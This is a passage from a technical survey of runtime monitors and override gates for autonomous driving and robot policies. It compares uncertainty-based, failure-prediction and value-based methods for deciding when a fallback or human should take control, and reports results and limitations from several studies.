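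### Early tests as failure predictors

Michelmore and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could warn of a crash. They used the Udacity simulator, where the car drove at about 15 mph on simple tracks without traffic. They first labelled 200 images by hand, marking an image safe if a straight line at the predicted steering angle stayed on the road for roughly three seconds of travel, and unsafe otherwise. Variance from the first network identified the unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.64, not far above chance. Mutual information from the second network reached 0.77. Because the two scores come from different networks, the choice of uncertainty measure may not explain the whole gap.

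They then let the car drive until it crashed. Mutual information worked best about three seconds ahead, when it flagged 73% of the moments before a crash and 28% of the moments in normal driving. At the simulator's six frames a second, the 28% rate means more than one false flag every second. In the first five crashes, the signal first crossed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact and its clearest peak came 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before, so a driver would not know from such a warning how much time was left.

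Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle on a larger scale in the same simulator. They trained three driving networks in fine weather and then added darkness, rain, snow and fog. In 72 simulations, they collected 765 labelled crashes and departures from the track. An alarm counted as a success only if it came more than four seconds before the failure. The most sensitive version flagged 77% of the three-second windows that led up to a failure (405 of 526) and 12% of the other windows. Its AUROC was 0.92, but only 28% of its alarms were correct.

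*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ensembles and dropout with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, a tool based on which parts of the image most affect the policy's output. The comparison used 265 failures of lane-keeping networks on the same simulator. Some happened in extreme weather, some in milder weather, and the rest in sunshine with networks that earlier researchers had deliberately trained badly. The table gives averages over these three groups.

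| Detector | Recall 1 s before | Recall 2 s before | Recall 3 s before | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

The ensemble of five was also faster than dropout, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6. The detection scores are probably optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues chose each detector's alarm level using the same failures they scored it on. The ensemble also did worse than its average in some conditions. In extreme weather, fewer than half of its alarms were correct, and in milder weather its recall three seconds ahead of a failure dropped to 70%.

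The badly trained networks show the difference between novelty and uncertainty. They failed in familiar sunny conditions, and SelfOracle caught only 41% of their failures three seconds in advance, while the ensemble of five networks caught 81%. But the ensemble consisted of good networks that scored recordings of the bad ones driving. A car whose whole ensemble shared the same bad training would not have better networks to check its driving.

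### The argument in premises

The case for overriding a policy because it is uncertain can be put in three premises:

1. The policy makes errors where its training data are thin.
2. The measure is high where the data are thin.
3. Thin data at this moment mean danger at this moment.

If all three hold, uncertainty tracks p, the chance of a crash if the policy keeps control. An override also requires a fallback that does better than the policy. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the fallback had full information about the car's state and the policy had only a camera, so the fallback was very unlikely to do worse. A backup controller that relies on the same camera in the same snow lacks that advantage.

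### Does the policy err where data are thin?

Kelly and colleagues' collision rates support the first premise, since the policy crashed 12 times as often from states above the doubt threshold. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, offer more recent evidence from whole models. On recorded drives, they measured how far each model's action was from the expert's, giving more weight to errors on frames where dropout produced high variance. Across 82 variants of a driving model, the correlation between this weighted error and the driving score in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, was 0.69. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. The best earlier measure reached 0.61. When an ensemble supplied the weights instead of dropout, the correlation rose to 0.80.

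So errors on uncertain frames predict closed-loop driving better than errors in general. The measure cannot yet serve as a gate, because it compares whole models rather than identifying when to intervene, and it needs the expert's action for every frame, which is not available on the road. Aich and colleagues also found that weights from one fixed model worked about as well for all 82 variants, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 for two choices of model. This suggests that the variance reflects how hard a frame is for any model more than what a particular model has failed to learn. On longer drives with a small remote-controlled car, the unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

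Policies also fail where data are plentiful. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that collided while turning left in dense traffic, even though its training data included that type of scene. The turns that Gao and colleagues' six models handled so badly were also ordinary. Policies can also cope where data are thin. In SelfOracle's tests, only about 6% of the windows in altered conditions led up to a failure, although the networks had not trained on any of those conditions. The first premise is true as a tendency, but a gate that relied on it alone would miss many failures and raise many false alarms.

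### Does the measure find thin data?

On the pendulum, a small problem, the states where EnsembleDAgger's variance test let the policy act clustered around the training data. With camera images, the results depend heavily on the method. Dropout and ensembles are both meant to measure a lack of data, but in Grewal and colleagues' tests, dropout's alarms were right less than half as often as the ensembles' alarms.

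A network's uncertainty may also depend on odd features of an image, such as colour. When Lee and colleagues added an unseen object to images of a simulated balancing task, uncertainty grew with the object's size, which is reasonable, but it was also extremely sensitive to the object's colour. They switched to greyscale images for that task. On a road, a gate with the same sensitivity might trigger for a brightly painted van but not for a grey one in the same position.

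Ensembles miss a different kind of error, because all the copies learn from the same recordings. If the recordings contain a misleading pattern, every copy can learn it, and the copies will then agree on the wrong action. This may explain why an uncertainty-based gate did not trigger during the wrong-way drive that Xue and colleagues present.

### Do thin data mean danger now?

EnsembleDAgger explicitly assumes that unfamiliar states are more likely to be close to danger, because a careful expert avoids dangerous states and the recordings therefore contain few of them. This is plausible for Kelly and colleagues' task, where the hazards were parked cars and the edges of the road, and the expert could steer well clear of both.

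The assumption that unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones is less plausible for ordinary traffic. On a two-lane road, careful drivers pass within a metre or two of oncoming cars many times an hour. A small steering error there could kill someone, even though the situation is very familiar. The paper that introduced EnsembleDAgger acknowledges this problem for "bottleneck" states, where the expert has to pass close to danger to reach the goal. Conversely, an empty car park under fresh snow may be unlike anything in the training data, yet a car could drift several metres there without hitting anything.

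It is also unclear whether uncertainty can show when to intervene. Stocco and Calzana expected failures to be harder to predict further ahead, but SelfOracle did almost as well six seconds ahead as it did close to the failure. They suggest that this is partly because their tracks always contained some unusual weather, and they advise caution about the result. If they are right, the tool was largely detecting rain and darkness, which lasted for much of the drive. Detecting those conditions could justify driving more slowly while they last, but it would not show when a gate should take control.

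### When danger becomes familiar

Even if dangerous areas are the ones with little data at first, training can change that. When a gate fires in a dangerous area, the expert takes over, and the expert's actions go into the training set. After retraining, all the copies have fitted those examples and agree with each other, so the variance falls and the gate stops firing, although the area has not changed. In the pendulum tests, the set of states in which the variance test let the policy act grew with each round of training. Human-gated training may speed this up, because Kelly and colleagues' method adds data only while the expert is in control after judging the car unsafe, so dangerous states become familiar fastest.

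Whether this is a fault depends on what the policy has learned. Suppose the unfamiliar bend in the table runs beside a steep drop, and the five copies settle around 2° after a few visits. If 2° is correct, the gate should not trigger, because the policy can now handle the bend and p is low even though the drop is still there. But if the expert made all the corrections at low speed, the bend may need a different angle at normal speed, and the copies may agree on an angle that takes the car over the edge.

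Hazards that appear only sometimes are worse. Suppose a cyclist comes out of a hidden path beside the road once in 200 visits. Most recordings show an expert driving straight past, so adding more of them makes the copies agree more firmly on doing that. The danger comes from something the cameras cannot see in time, and measures of missing data are designed to exclude this kind of uncertainty. An estimate of noise such as Lee and colleagues' σ² might capture this uncertainty, but only if the recordings contain enough encounters with cyclists.

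### Better estimators and combined signals

Many of the poor results may come from poor estimators. The gap between dropout and ensembles supports this explanation, as does the improvement from 0.69 to 0.80 in Aich and colleagues' tests. But a better estimator strengthens only the second premise. Even a perfect measure of where data is sparse would not detect oncoming traffic, and it would stop flagging the bend once data there was no longer sparse.

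They can also use uncertainty to slow the car down instead of overriding the policy, or to choose which recordings to save for later training. Neither use requires the third premise to hold at every moment.

A more ambitious approach is to combine uncertainty with other signals. REDOUBT checks whether the scene is familiar and whether the planner's output is uncertain, and treats the scene as safe only if it passes both checks. An unfamiliar scene therefore counts as unsafe even if the planner is confident. Using both checks catches cases that either would miss alone, but it also produces more false alarms. If each check independently flagged 5% of safe scenes, the pair would flag almost 10%.

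Wang and colleagues tested it with four planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded traffic that also works as a simulator. They counted the rarer half of its scenario types as unfamiliar. The combined system caught 90.5% of "potential unsafe scenarios", compared with 66% and 55% for two simpler methods, though a gate that always fired would catch 100%. The category includes every unfamiliar scene, and about 11 of the 90.5 percentage points come from unfamiliar scenes that the planner drove through without a violation.

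The results for actual violations are weaker. In simulations where other road users reacted to the car, the output check had an average AUROC of 0.76 for collisions that were the car's fault and 0.79 for leaving the drivable area. To catch 95% of those collisions, it would also have to flag 58% of the cases without one.

The output check combines the planner's confidence in its candidate paths with a network trained to predict whether the chosen path will come too close to an obstacle or leave the drivable area. The network's task is closer to predicting failure than to measuring uncertainty. For collisions, a score based on the planner's confidence alone reached 0.66, the network alone reached 0.72, and the two together reached 0.76. For leaving the drivable area, adding confidence to the network changed the score by less than 0.01.

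## Predicted failure as the reason to intervene

The network in REDOUBT's output check is a failure predictor, a model trained on labelled outcomes to estimate the chance that the policy will soon fail. It estimates p more directly than uncertainty does, and it can flag situations that the policy has encountered often but still handles badly. Training it requires deciding what counts as a failure and collecting enough examples.

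### Label, horizon and inputs

Training fits a function f so that

f(x) ≈ Pr(a failure occurs within the next W seconds | x).

The input x may be camera images, the car's speed, the planned path or the policy's internal values. The label records whether a failure followed within the horizon W.

A longer horizon gives more warning, but it also labels more ordinary driving as dangerous. With a horizon of two seconds and 20 frames a second, the 40 frames before a crash are positive examples, while a frame 2.1 seconds before the crash is a negative example, although it looks almost the same as the first positive frame. Many failures also have no clear starting point. For *FailPoint-X* (2026), a collection of robot failures, an annotator marked an interval of 10 to 40 frames for each failure, from the earliest frame at which it might have begun to a frame by which it had certainly happened.

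The label matters even more than the horizon, because it determines what the predictor learns to predict. The table applies three common labels to invented cases.

| What the policy does | Deviates from an expert | Crashes within 2 s | A person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left safely where the expert turned right | Yes | No | Only if they wanted to go right |
| Brakes late but stops in time | If the limit is tight | No | Probably |
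| Steers like the expert but does not brake for a stopped lorry | Not if only steering counts | Yes | If they notice in time |
| Drifts toward a wall four seconds away | Yes | Not yet | Probably |

Crashes are the most direct label for failure, but they are rare and expensive to collect outside a simulator. Deviation from an expert is much easier to record, and two early driving studies used it as their label.

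### Deviation from a reference driver

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a small safety classifier to DAgger and called the result SafeDAgger. Their policy steers and brakes from camera images in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The reference driver is a rule-based program with access to the car's exact position and its distance from other cars. A moment counts as unsafe if

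(policy's steering − reference driver's steering)² > 0.0025.

Steering runs from −1 to 1, so the limit is a difference of 0.05. About 22% of the initial training images were unsafe by this standard. The classifier predicts the label from values in one of the policy's inner layers, without querying the reference driver. If it predicts "unsafe", the reference driver takes over.

The label leaves out braking. If the policy and the reference driver both steer straight toward a stopped lorry and only the reference driver brakes, the moment counts as safe.

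On the three test tracks, a policy trained by plain imitation drove badly alone but perfectly with the classifier, which handed control to the reference driver 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of retraining on the moments the classifier picked out, the policy drove perfectly without help. The results followed a similar trend when the classifier predicted the deviation one second ahead, which would leave some time for a handover. Cai and colleagues later replaced the fixed limit with a learned score that is high where the policy's action conflicts most with the expert's intent.

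Zhang and Cho's results show that a few handovers can be enough, but not that the classifier chose the right moments, because they didn't compare it with handing over equally often at arbitrary times. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, made that comparison on recordings of real driving in Switzerland. Their driving model predicts speed and steering-wheel angle from video and the car's recent motion. They count it as failing if, at any point in the next two seconds, either prediction differs too much from what the human driver did. They tried three limits, from 2 km/h and 5° to 5 km/h and 10°.

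They divided about 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts, one for training the driving model, one for training the failure predictor and one for testing both. The predictor needed separate training data because a model makes unusually few errors on its own training examples. A predictor trained on those same examples would learn to predict that the model hardly ever fails.

The test assumed that a person would drive a fixed share of the time and compared giving that person the scenes with the highest predicted risk with handing over at regular intervals. With 25% manual driving, the predictor's "safety gain" over regular handovers was 19% under the strictest limit and 154% under the loosest. The paper gives no formula for the gain, but the figures make sense as a ratio of the failures that remain under each method. On that reading, regular handovers avoid 25% of failures, and the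 predictor avoids about 37% under the strictest limit and 70% under the loosest. The predictor also did better than handing over when dropout gave the highest uncertainty.

This is good evidence that a model trained on failures can find them better than an uncertainty score can, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The human driver's actions define the correct answer, so handing a scene to the human removes the failure by definition and makes q zero. Hecker and colleagues also found that failures were common at junctions, partly because the driving model did not know where the driver wanted to go. A model that went straight where the driver turned would count as failing even if the road ahead was clear.

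### Learning from a person's interventions

People who supervise a robot intervene when they think something is going wrong, so their interventions can serve as labels without anyone letting the robot fail. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, used such labels to train a monitor for robot arms.

The system first compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers. A dynamics model learns to predict the next list from the current one and the robot's action. The policy uses the same lists, so the system can simulate ten steps ahead by alternating between the policy and the dynamics model. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the dynamics model predicts the next list. The dynamics model has a random component, and the system simulates 200 futures at a time.

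A classifier then scores the imagined states. Its failure examples are the states just before a person intervened. It has separate classes for normal operation and for the intervention itself, because those states often resemble failures and separating them made the classifier more accurate. The system averages the scores over the imagined futures and requests help if the average exceeds a limit for several recent states. It also requests help if the imagined states are novel, meaning far from anything in the expert's demonstrations. In two simulated tasks, using both checks worked better than using either alone.

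Liu and colleagues compared their monitor with *ThriftyDAgger* while keeping the number of interventions similar. In the third round of use, the human and robot together succeeded in 92.5% of attempts to pack coffee pods with the monitor and 57.5% with *ThriftyDAgger*. For assembling gears, the rates were 82.9% and 70.0%. A person had to watch constantly during the first round because there were no interventions to learn from yet.

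They also measured how well the alarms matched the moments that a person had marked, dividing the number of time steps flagged by both by the number flagged by either. The result was between 0.21 and 0.32, higher than for the other methods on all four tasks. Even at 0.32, if the person and the monitor flag the same number of steps, the person flags fewer than half of the steps that the monitor does. One person labeled each task. Mistakes in these slow tasks are also fairly easy to undo, whereas a car heading for a junction leaves no time to pause and correct one.

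### What an intervention records

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people intervene, using eight participants who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The estimated gap between the robot's action and the best available one was nearly the same when people intervened as at other moments. But in the steps before an intervention, progress toward the goal had stalled or reversed. If drivers behave similarly, a predictor trained on their interventions could learn to flag annoying but safe behavior, such as waiting too long at a roundabout.

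Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to any fault. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* presents 16,446 takeovers from driver-assistance systems. About 60% of them involved a turn, a lane change or a stop for a traffic light or sign, so a predictor trained on the raw log would mostly learn to recognise junctions.

A model trained to forecast driver takeovers could instead learn to detect ones that have already begun. This accounted for most of the apparent foresight of one model that Wang and colleagues tested on BATON. With pedal and steering signals as inputs, the model had an average precision of 0.478, against a base rate of 0.120. Without those signals, and with at least a second left before the driver acted, its average precision was 0.056, against a base rate of 0.035.

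Researchers can clean such labels. *ValueFormer* (2026), a failure detector for robots, does not use the takeover signal directly, partly because frames recorded during a takeover show the human's actions rather than the policy's. Only 20% of its training frames have labels derived from takeovers, and its validation data consist entirely of failures that people marked by hand.

### Reading the policy's internal features

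Liang and colleagues use crashes and rule violations as labels, which they can collect safely in the CARLA simulator. Their monitor, SRP, reads the internal features of a trained driving policy without changing it. These features are lists of numbers in three groups. Actor features describe nearby vehicles and pedestrians, ego features describe the car's own motion and plan, and map features describe the road.

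For each group, SRP learns a risk direction, which is a set of weights w and a constant b. If x is the list of features for one vehicle, its risk score is

ℓ = w · x + b.

The weights show which features raise the score and by how much. All the vehicles share one set of weights, while the ego and map features have their own.

SRP then has to combine the scores into one alarm signal, a step called pooling. A plain average could hide one dangerous vehicle among many harmless ones. Adding up the exponentials of the scores would keep the dangerous vehicle prominent, but the total would rise with the number of vehicles. SRP therefore takes

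g = log[(1/N) · Σ exp(ℓₙ)],

where N is the number of scores, and turns g into a number between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Suppose three elements score −4 and one scores 2. Their average is −2.5, which would give an alarm signal of 0.08. SRP's formula gives g = 0.62 and a signal of 0.65, so the one high score dominates.

Each frame is labeled by whether a failure occurs in the following two seconds. Failures include collisions, red-light violations, stop-sign violations and departures from the route. During training, SRP also makes separate predictions for collisions with road users, collisions with static objects, and rule violations. The alarm doesn't use these extra predictions, but training with them raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.833 on the DriveTransformer policy. On that policy, the monitor has only about 2,300 trainable parameters and adds less than 3% to the running time.

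Its strongest competitor on DriveTransformer was temporal consistency, which raises an alarm when the policy's recent plans and controls change too much from moment to moment. Liang and colleagues compared the two methods twice, first with thresholds chosen on the test routes, then with thresholds chosen on separate routes and kept fixed.

| Measure on DriveTransformer | SRP, chosen on test | Consistency, chosen on test | SRP, fixed in advance | Consistency, fixed in advance |
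|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.715 | 0.833 | 0.715 |
| Failure frames flagged | 30.0% | 14.5% | 25.6% | 12.6% |
| Failures with a warning | 49.7% | 50.5% | 43.7% | 60.1% |
| Average lead time | 0.70 s | 0.63 s | 0.62 s | 0.71 s |

The fixed thresholds are the fairer test because developers can't tune a gate on crashes that haven't happened yet. With these thresholds, temporal consistency warned before more failures than SRP, gave earlier warnings, and wrongly flagged slightly fewer safe frames (4.3%, compared with 5.2%). On the other two policies, SRP still warned before more failures than temporal consistency did (76.5% compared with 55.7% on UniAD, and 81.2% compared with 69.8% on VAD).

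On DriveTransformer, SRP can flag twice as many failure frames as temporal consistency and still warn before fewer failures, because one flagged frame counts as a warning. A monitor with flickering alarms can therefore score well by chance. If it flagged 5% of frames independently at random, it would flag at least one of the 40 frames before a failure 87% of the time. Real alarms come in clumps, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. On UniAD, one monitor with an AUROC of 0.52, barely above guessing, still warned before 49.5% of failures. Temporal consistency is better than guessing, so chance is unlikely to explain its whole lead on DriveTransformer. But a gate that required several consecutive flagged frames would probably lose more of temporal consistency's scattered warnings than of SRP's.

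Training also accounts for much of SRP's higher AUROC. When Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the signals behind temporal consistency, using the same kind of failure labels, its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.791, almost exactly what SRP achieved without its extra training task. SRP's warnings depended mostly on the ego features. With those features alone, SRP warned before 49.5% of failures, compared with 49.7% with all features and 31.0% without the ego features.

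### Does a monitor need internal features?

If the car's motion and planned path contain most of the information that predicts failure, a monitor might not need data from inside the policy. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* tests this on VAD, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. One monitor receives 512 numbers from inside the policy. Another receives only 24, of which three encode the driving command, nine describe the car's state, and twelve are the coordinates of the six points on the planned path. A third receives both sets.

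The main label marks a failure if the planned path averages more than two metres from the human driver's path over three seconds. The table gives the AUROC for this label and four others.

| Failure label | State, command and path | Internal features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.924 | 0.868 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.909 | 0.875 | 0.903 |
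| Heading more than 10° off | 0.922 | 0.910 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of another road user | 0.703 | 0.705 | not reported |
| Touches the road boundary when the human did not | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.802 |

Adding the internal features never gave a statistically clear improvement. The result was similar for LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps. A monitor that used only the network's finished maps reached 0.825, and one that used its internal features reached 0.780. Novelty scores did far worse on VAD. For a label that combined path error with collisions, scores from the camera images and from the policy's overhead view of the scene had AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526.

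The comparison of 0.924 with 0.868 is partly circular, because the better monitor receives the planned path as input and the label is a distance measured from that path. The last two rows of the table are a better test. Neither monitor receives the true positions of road users or the true road boundary, and the 24 numbers still do about as well or better. This may be because they indicate the type of situation, since a slow car with a curved path is probably at a junction.

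Deviation is also a poor measure of danger on these recordings. After three seconds, 79.2% of the planned paths were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's position, while 31.5% were more than a metre to one side. Much of the error is therefore a difference in speed or timing, which may be harmless. Heading errors were most common on strongly curved paths, where every monitor was close to chance at predicting them.

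The two studies seem to disagree about the value of internal features because they test different things. Liang and colleagues show that internal features can predict failures while a policy drives in a simulator, and that these features rank frames better than several monitors based on the policy's outputs. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* shows that predictive features may still add nothing once a trained monitor has the car's state and planned path, but it uses recordings, where the planned path never puts the car in danger. Training the 24-number monitor on crashes in closed loop and then adding the internal features would settle whether they help in driving, but neither study does this. Until someone does, the simpler monitor is a sensible default because it does not require access to the policy's internals.

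### From a likely failure to an override

A failure prediction can be wrong. In one drive, Xue and colleagues' failure-based gate triggered a request for help near a dangerous zone although the car was safe. Even a correct prediction estimates only p, and the override inequality also depends on q and the cost of switching.

Many predictors do not output p either. Because failures are rare, Liang and colleagues give each failure frame extra weight in training, equal to the ratio of safe frames to failure frames. If 5% of frames precede a failure, the weight v is 95/5 = 19. A perfectly fitted predictor would then output

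r = vp / (vp + 1 − p),

so a frame with a true failure chance of 5% would get a score of 0.5, and a score of 0.9 would mean a chance of about 32%. The weighting does not affect the ranking of frames, so the AUROC stays the same. It does matter to an engineer who wants to override whenever p exceeds q + c/H. The engineer can reverse the formula or recalibrate the scores on ordinary driving.

The right intervention also depends on the type of failure, but SRP uses a single alarm for both an imminent collision and a departure from the planned route. Braking hard may prevent the collision, but it won't help a car that has taken the wrong exit. The monitor's separate predictions for each type of failure could help choose a response, though Liang and colleagues use them only for training and diagnosis.

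Timing can change q within a fraction of a second. In simulated drives by Zhong and colleagues, when the system had already found a safe way out, delaying the expert's takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the road user that had triggered it from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than the default brought no clear improvement. A slightly late prediction can therefore be much less useful, while a very early one may bring no benefit and cause more false alarms. The system also sometimes found no safe plan in cases that did not end in a crash, so a forecast of certain failure can be wrong too.

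### Labels from cautious people

A predictor trained on interventions estimates the chance that a supervisor would take over. If the supervisor is cautious, this can be much higher than the chance of a crash. If a supervisor takes over 20 times for every crash that the policy would have had, a predictor that reproduced those takeovers perfectly would flag cases of which 5% would have ended in a crash.

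This may still be good enough. In the earlier example, with q at 0.1%, an override was worthwhile whenever p exceeded 0.6%, so a supervisor could take over about 160 times per prevented crash before the takeovers did more harm than good. Caution becomes a problem when switching has serious downsides, or when the person was reacting to something other than danger.

Some takeovers seem to reflect a difference in driving style. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* fits a model to how drivers brake after taking over and applies it to the seconds before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. Some of these cars may have been about to crash, and others may have braked later than the driver would have. The recordings do not show what would have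 happened if the assistance had stayed on, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

Testing the predictor against the same person's interventions does not reveal whether it is overcautious, since a perfect copy of an overcautious supervisor would get a perfect score. Liu and colleagues' agreement measure has this limitation, although their success rates provide a separate check. In a simulator, engineers can return to the moment of each takeover and leave the policy in control. If the policy avoids a crash, the takeover becomes a negative example for a crash predictor. Engineers can also keep the original label to train a separate predictor of discomfort, since discomfort might justify a gentler response than an override.

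### Predictors that go stale

A failure label describes how one version of a policy behaved. If retraining teaches the policy to handle roundabouts, a predictor that learned to flag roundabouts will raise false alarms there. If the same retraining makes the policy worse at merging, the predictor has no examples of the new failures and will probably miss them.

Zhang and Cho therefore retrain their safety classifier after every update to the policy, and Liu and colleagues retrain theirs after each round of use. SRP is especially vulnerable to policy updates because its risk directions apply to the features of one particular network. Retraining can rearrange those features, so that the same weights measure something else. If a monitor uses speed and planned path, its inputs keep their meaning, although their relationship to failure can still change. Liang and colleagues tested SRP on new routes,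 where fixed thresholds still gave warnings before 50–72% of failures, but they kept the policy the same.

Retraining the predictor also requires new examples of failure, which become rarer as the policy improves. If the policy fails once every ten hours, collecting 500 failures takes 5,000 hours of driving, and the engineers may have updated the policy again by then. Simulation can produce failures faster, but they are useful only if the policy fails in the same ways there as on the road.

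A working gate makes recorded crashes even scarcer, because it prevents some that would otherwise have been recorded. If engineers label a drive in which the gate prevented a crash as a success for the policy, the retrained predictor will learn not to predict failure in the situations where the gate was most useful. They can avoid this by leaving overridden moments out of the safe examples and replaying them in a simulator with the gate switched off.

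## Long-term value and recoverability as the reason to intervene

Unlike a failure predictor, a value-based gate estimates the outcome under both the learned policy and the fallback, and selects whichever has the better estimate. It can also include outcomes beyond the next few seconds, so an override that avoids one problem but causes a worse one half a minute later is rated as a bad choice.

### Comparing two futures

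In reinforcement learning, each step of a drive earns a reward, which might be positive for progress and negative for a collision. The value of a situation is the average total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

value = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its full amount.

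Let Q(s, 1) be the value of giving the fallback control in state s, and Q(s, 0) the value of leaving the policy in control. The gate switches when

Q(s, 1) > Q(s, 0).

If the only rewards are penalties for crashing and for switching, and the gate looks just a few seconds ahead, this is the override inequality in another form. With the earlier figures for the icy bend, the values are −200 for the policy and −240 for the fallback, so the policy keeps control. Near the parked car, they are −100 for the policy and −60 for the fallback, so the gate switches to the fallback.

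Over a whole drive, the comparison also includes what happens after the switch to the fallback. A fallback that stops in a fast lane may avoid the immediate hazard and still have a low value, because another car may hit the stopped car from behind. Nobody can measure these values directly, so designers have to choose the rewards and train a network to predict their totals.

### Estimated success in ThriftyDAgger

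Hoque and colleagues took a step in this direction with ThriftyDAgger. Its gate requests help if a state is novel, meaning that several copies of the policy disagree about what to do, or if it is risky. Risk is

1 − (discounted chance that the robot reaches its goal under its own policy),

and a network learns to estimate that chance. The risk test is meant for familiar bottlenecks, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

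On a simulated version of that task, a robot trained with both tests later succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. With either test removed, it succeeded in 49. When the gate stayed on after training and a person answered its requests, the robot and the person succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 of 20 without the novelty test. Hoque and colleagues advise trusting the risk estimate only near the states in its training data, which may be why removing the novelty test lowered success so much.

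The risk score describes only the policy. If neither the robot nor the person could fit the ring, the score would be high and the gate would still call the person. Discounting also distorts the score. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed has a "risk" of 0.10 if success is 10 steps away and 0.63 if it is 100 steps away. On a long drive, a gate using this score could request help simply because the destination is far away.

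### Judging an action by where it leads

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compare the policy with the fallback directly. They give the example of a car behind a slow vehicle. The policy wants to overtake, but the fallback would stay behind. A gate that switches whenever the two disagree would never let the policy overtake, so the car could never drive better than a timid fallback. Their method, TS2C, switches only if

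V_F(s) − Q_F(s, L(s)) > ε.

V_F(s) is the value if the fallback drives from now on. Q_F(s, L(s)) is the value if the policy acts for one more step and the fallback drives after that. The gate therefore lets the policy continue as long as Q_F(s, L(s)) is not much lower than V_F(s), which means the fallback could still take over after one more step with little loss of value.

Small losses can add up, because the policy may lose slightly less than ε at every step without triggering the gate. If the values are exact, the method still guarantees that the combined driving is worse than the fallback's by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) had already proved safety guarantees for a related gate, whose performance was limited only by how often it would override the best possible policy.

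TS2C needs a reward for every step. MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads and traffic, provides one based on speed and distance, plus 20 points for reaching the destination. On real roads, the reward must come from another source. The learned values can also be wrong in unfamiliar states, so TS2C trains several value networks and hands control to the fallback if their estimates differ too much. In the simulator, the learned policy eventually outperformed mediocre fallbacks, and the gate soon intervened in only a few states.

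### How AGSA learns from human judgments

In AGSA (Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy), Xue and colleagues obtain the gate's rewards from people. When the gate requests help, a person drives for four time steps and then makes two judgments:

- The verdict, I, records whether the situation was worth an intervention.
- The preference records whether this stretch of human driving was better than the previous one, worse or about the same.

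People make these judgments afterwards, so tiredness or a slow network connection should affect them less than a decision to grab the wheel.

A reward model then learns a reward for each step that fits the preferences. If the steps in stretch A have a total reward of A and those in stretch B have a total of B, the model predicts that the person will prefer stretch A with probability

e^A / (e^A + e^B).

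With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the person's answers.

For a request, the gate earns

I + λ · (total learned reward over the stretch),

where λ is 0.03. While the policy drives, the gate earns λ times the learned reward for each step. Reinforcement learning turns these rewards into Q(s, 1) and Q(s, 0), and the gate requests help when Q(s, 1) is higher. In the version with simulated feedback, an unnecessary request has a verdict of 0. The verdict can therefore reward a good request but never penalises a bad one, so most of the gate's restraint has to come from the learned preferences.

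The policy receives a reward of −1 for its last action before each time the gate requests help and 0 for its other actions, so it learns to avoid situations in which the gate would request help. Because it does not copy the human's actions, clumsy human driving does not directly teach it to drive clumsily.

The action just before a request may not be the one that caused the problem. Reinforcement learning can pass the penalty back to earlier actions. If an action makes a request ten steps later certain, its value falls by about 0.91. But learning this takes many examples, and a gate that triggers late makes it harder. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) finds that delays in human interventions can significantly harm a policy that learns by imitation, and that longer delays make it harder to identify which actions caused the problem. In AGSA, a late request could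 penalise a sensible attempt to recover from an earlier mistake.

### AGSA's driving results

Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in MetaDrive with college students who had used keyboard controls but had little or no experience with the simulator. Random control delays and changes in speed imitated remote driving. The researchers trained each method in the table for 20,000 steps with each of three random seeds, then tested the policies on new maps with no gate or human help.

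| Training method | Human steps | Test success | Test return | Test safety cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 7,900 | 40% | 264 | 5.78 |
| Failure-detection gate | 9,400 | 0% | 71 | 1.92 |
| Uncertainty gate (EnsembleDAgger) | 17,300 | 0% | 38 | 8.38 |
| Human-gated (RLIF) | 20,000 | 19% | 170 | 3.90 |

The return is the total reward for a drive, and the safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road. Human steps include time spent watching as well as driving, so the human-gated method used all 20,000.

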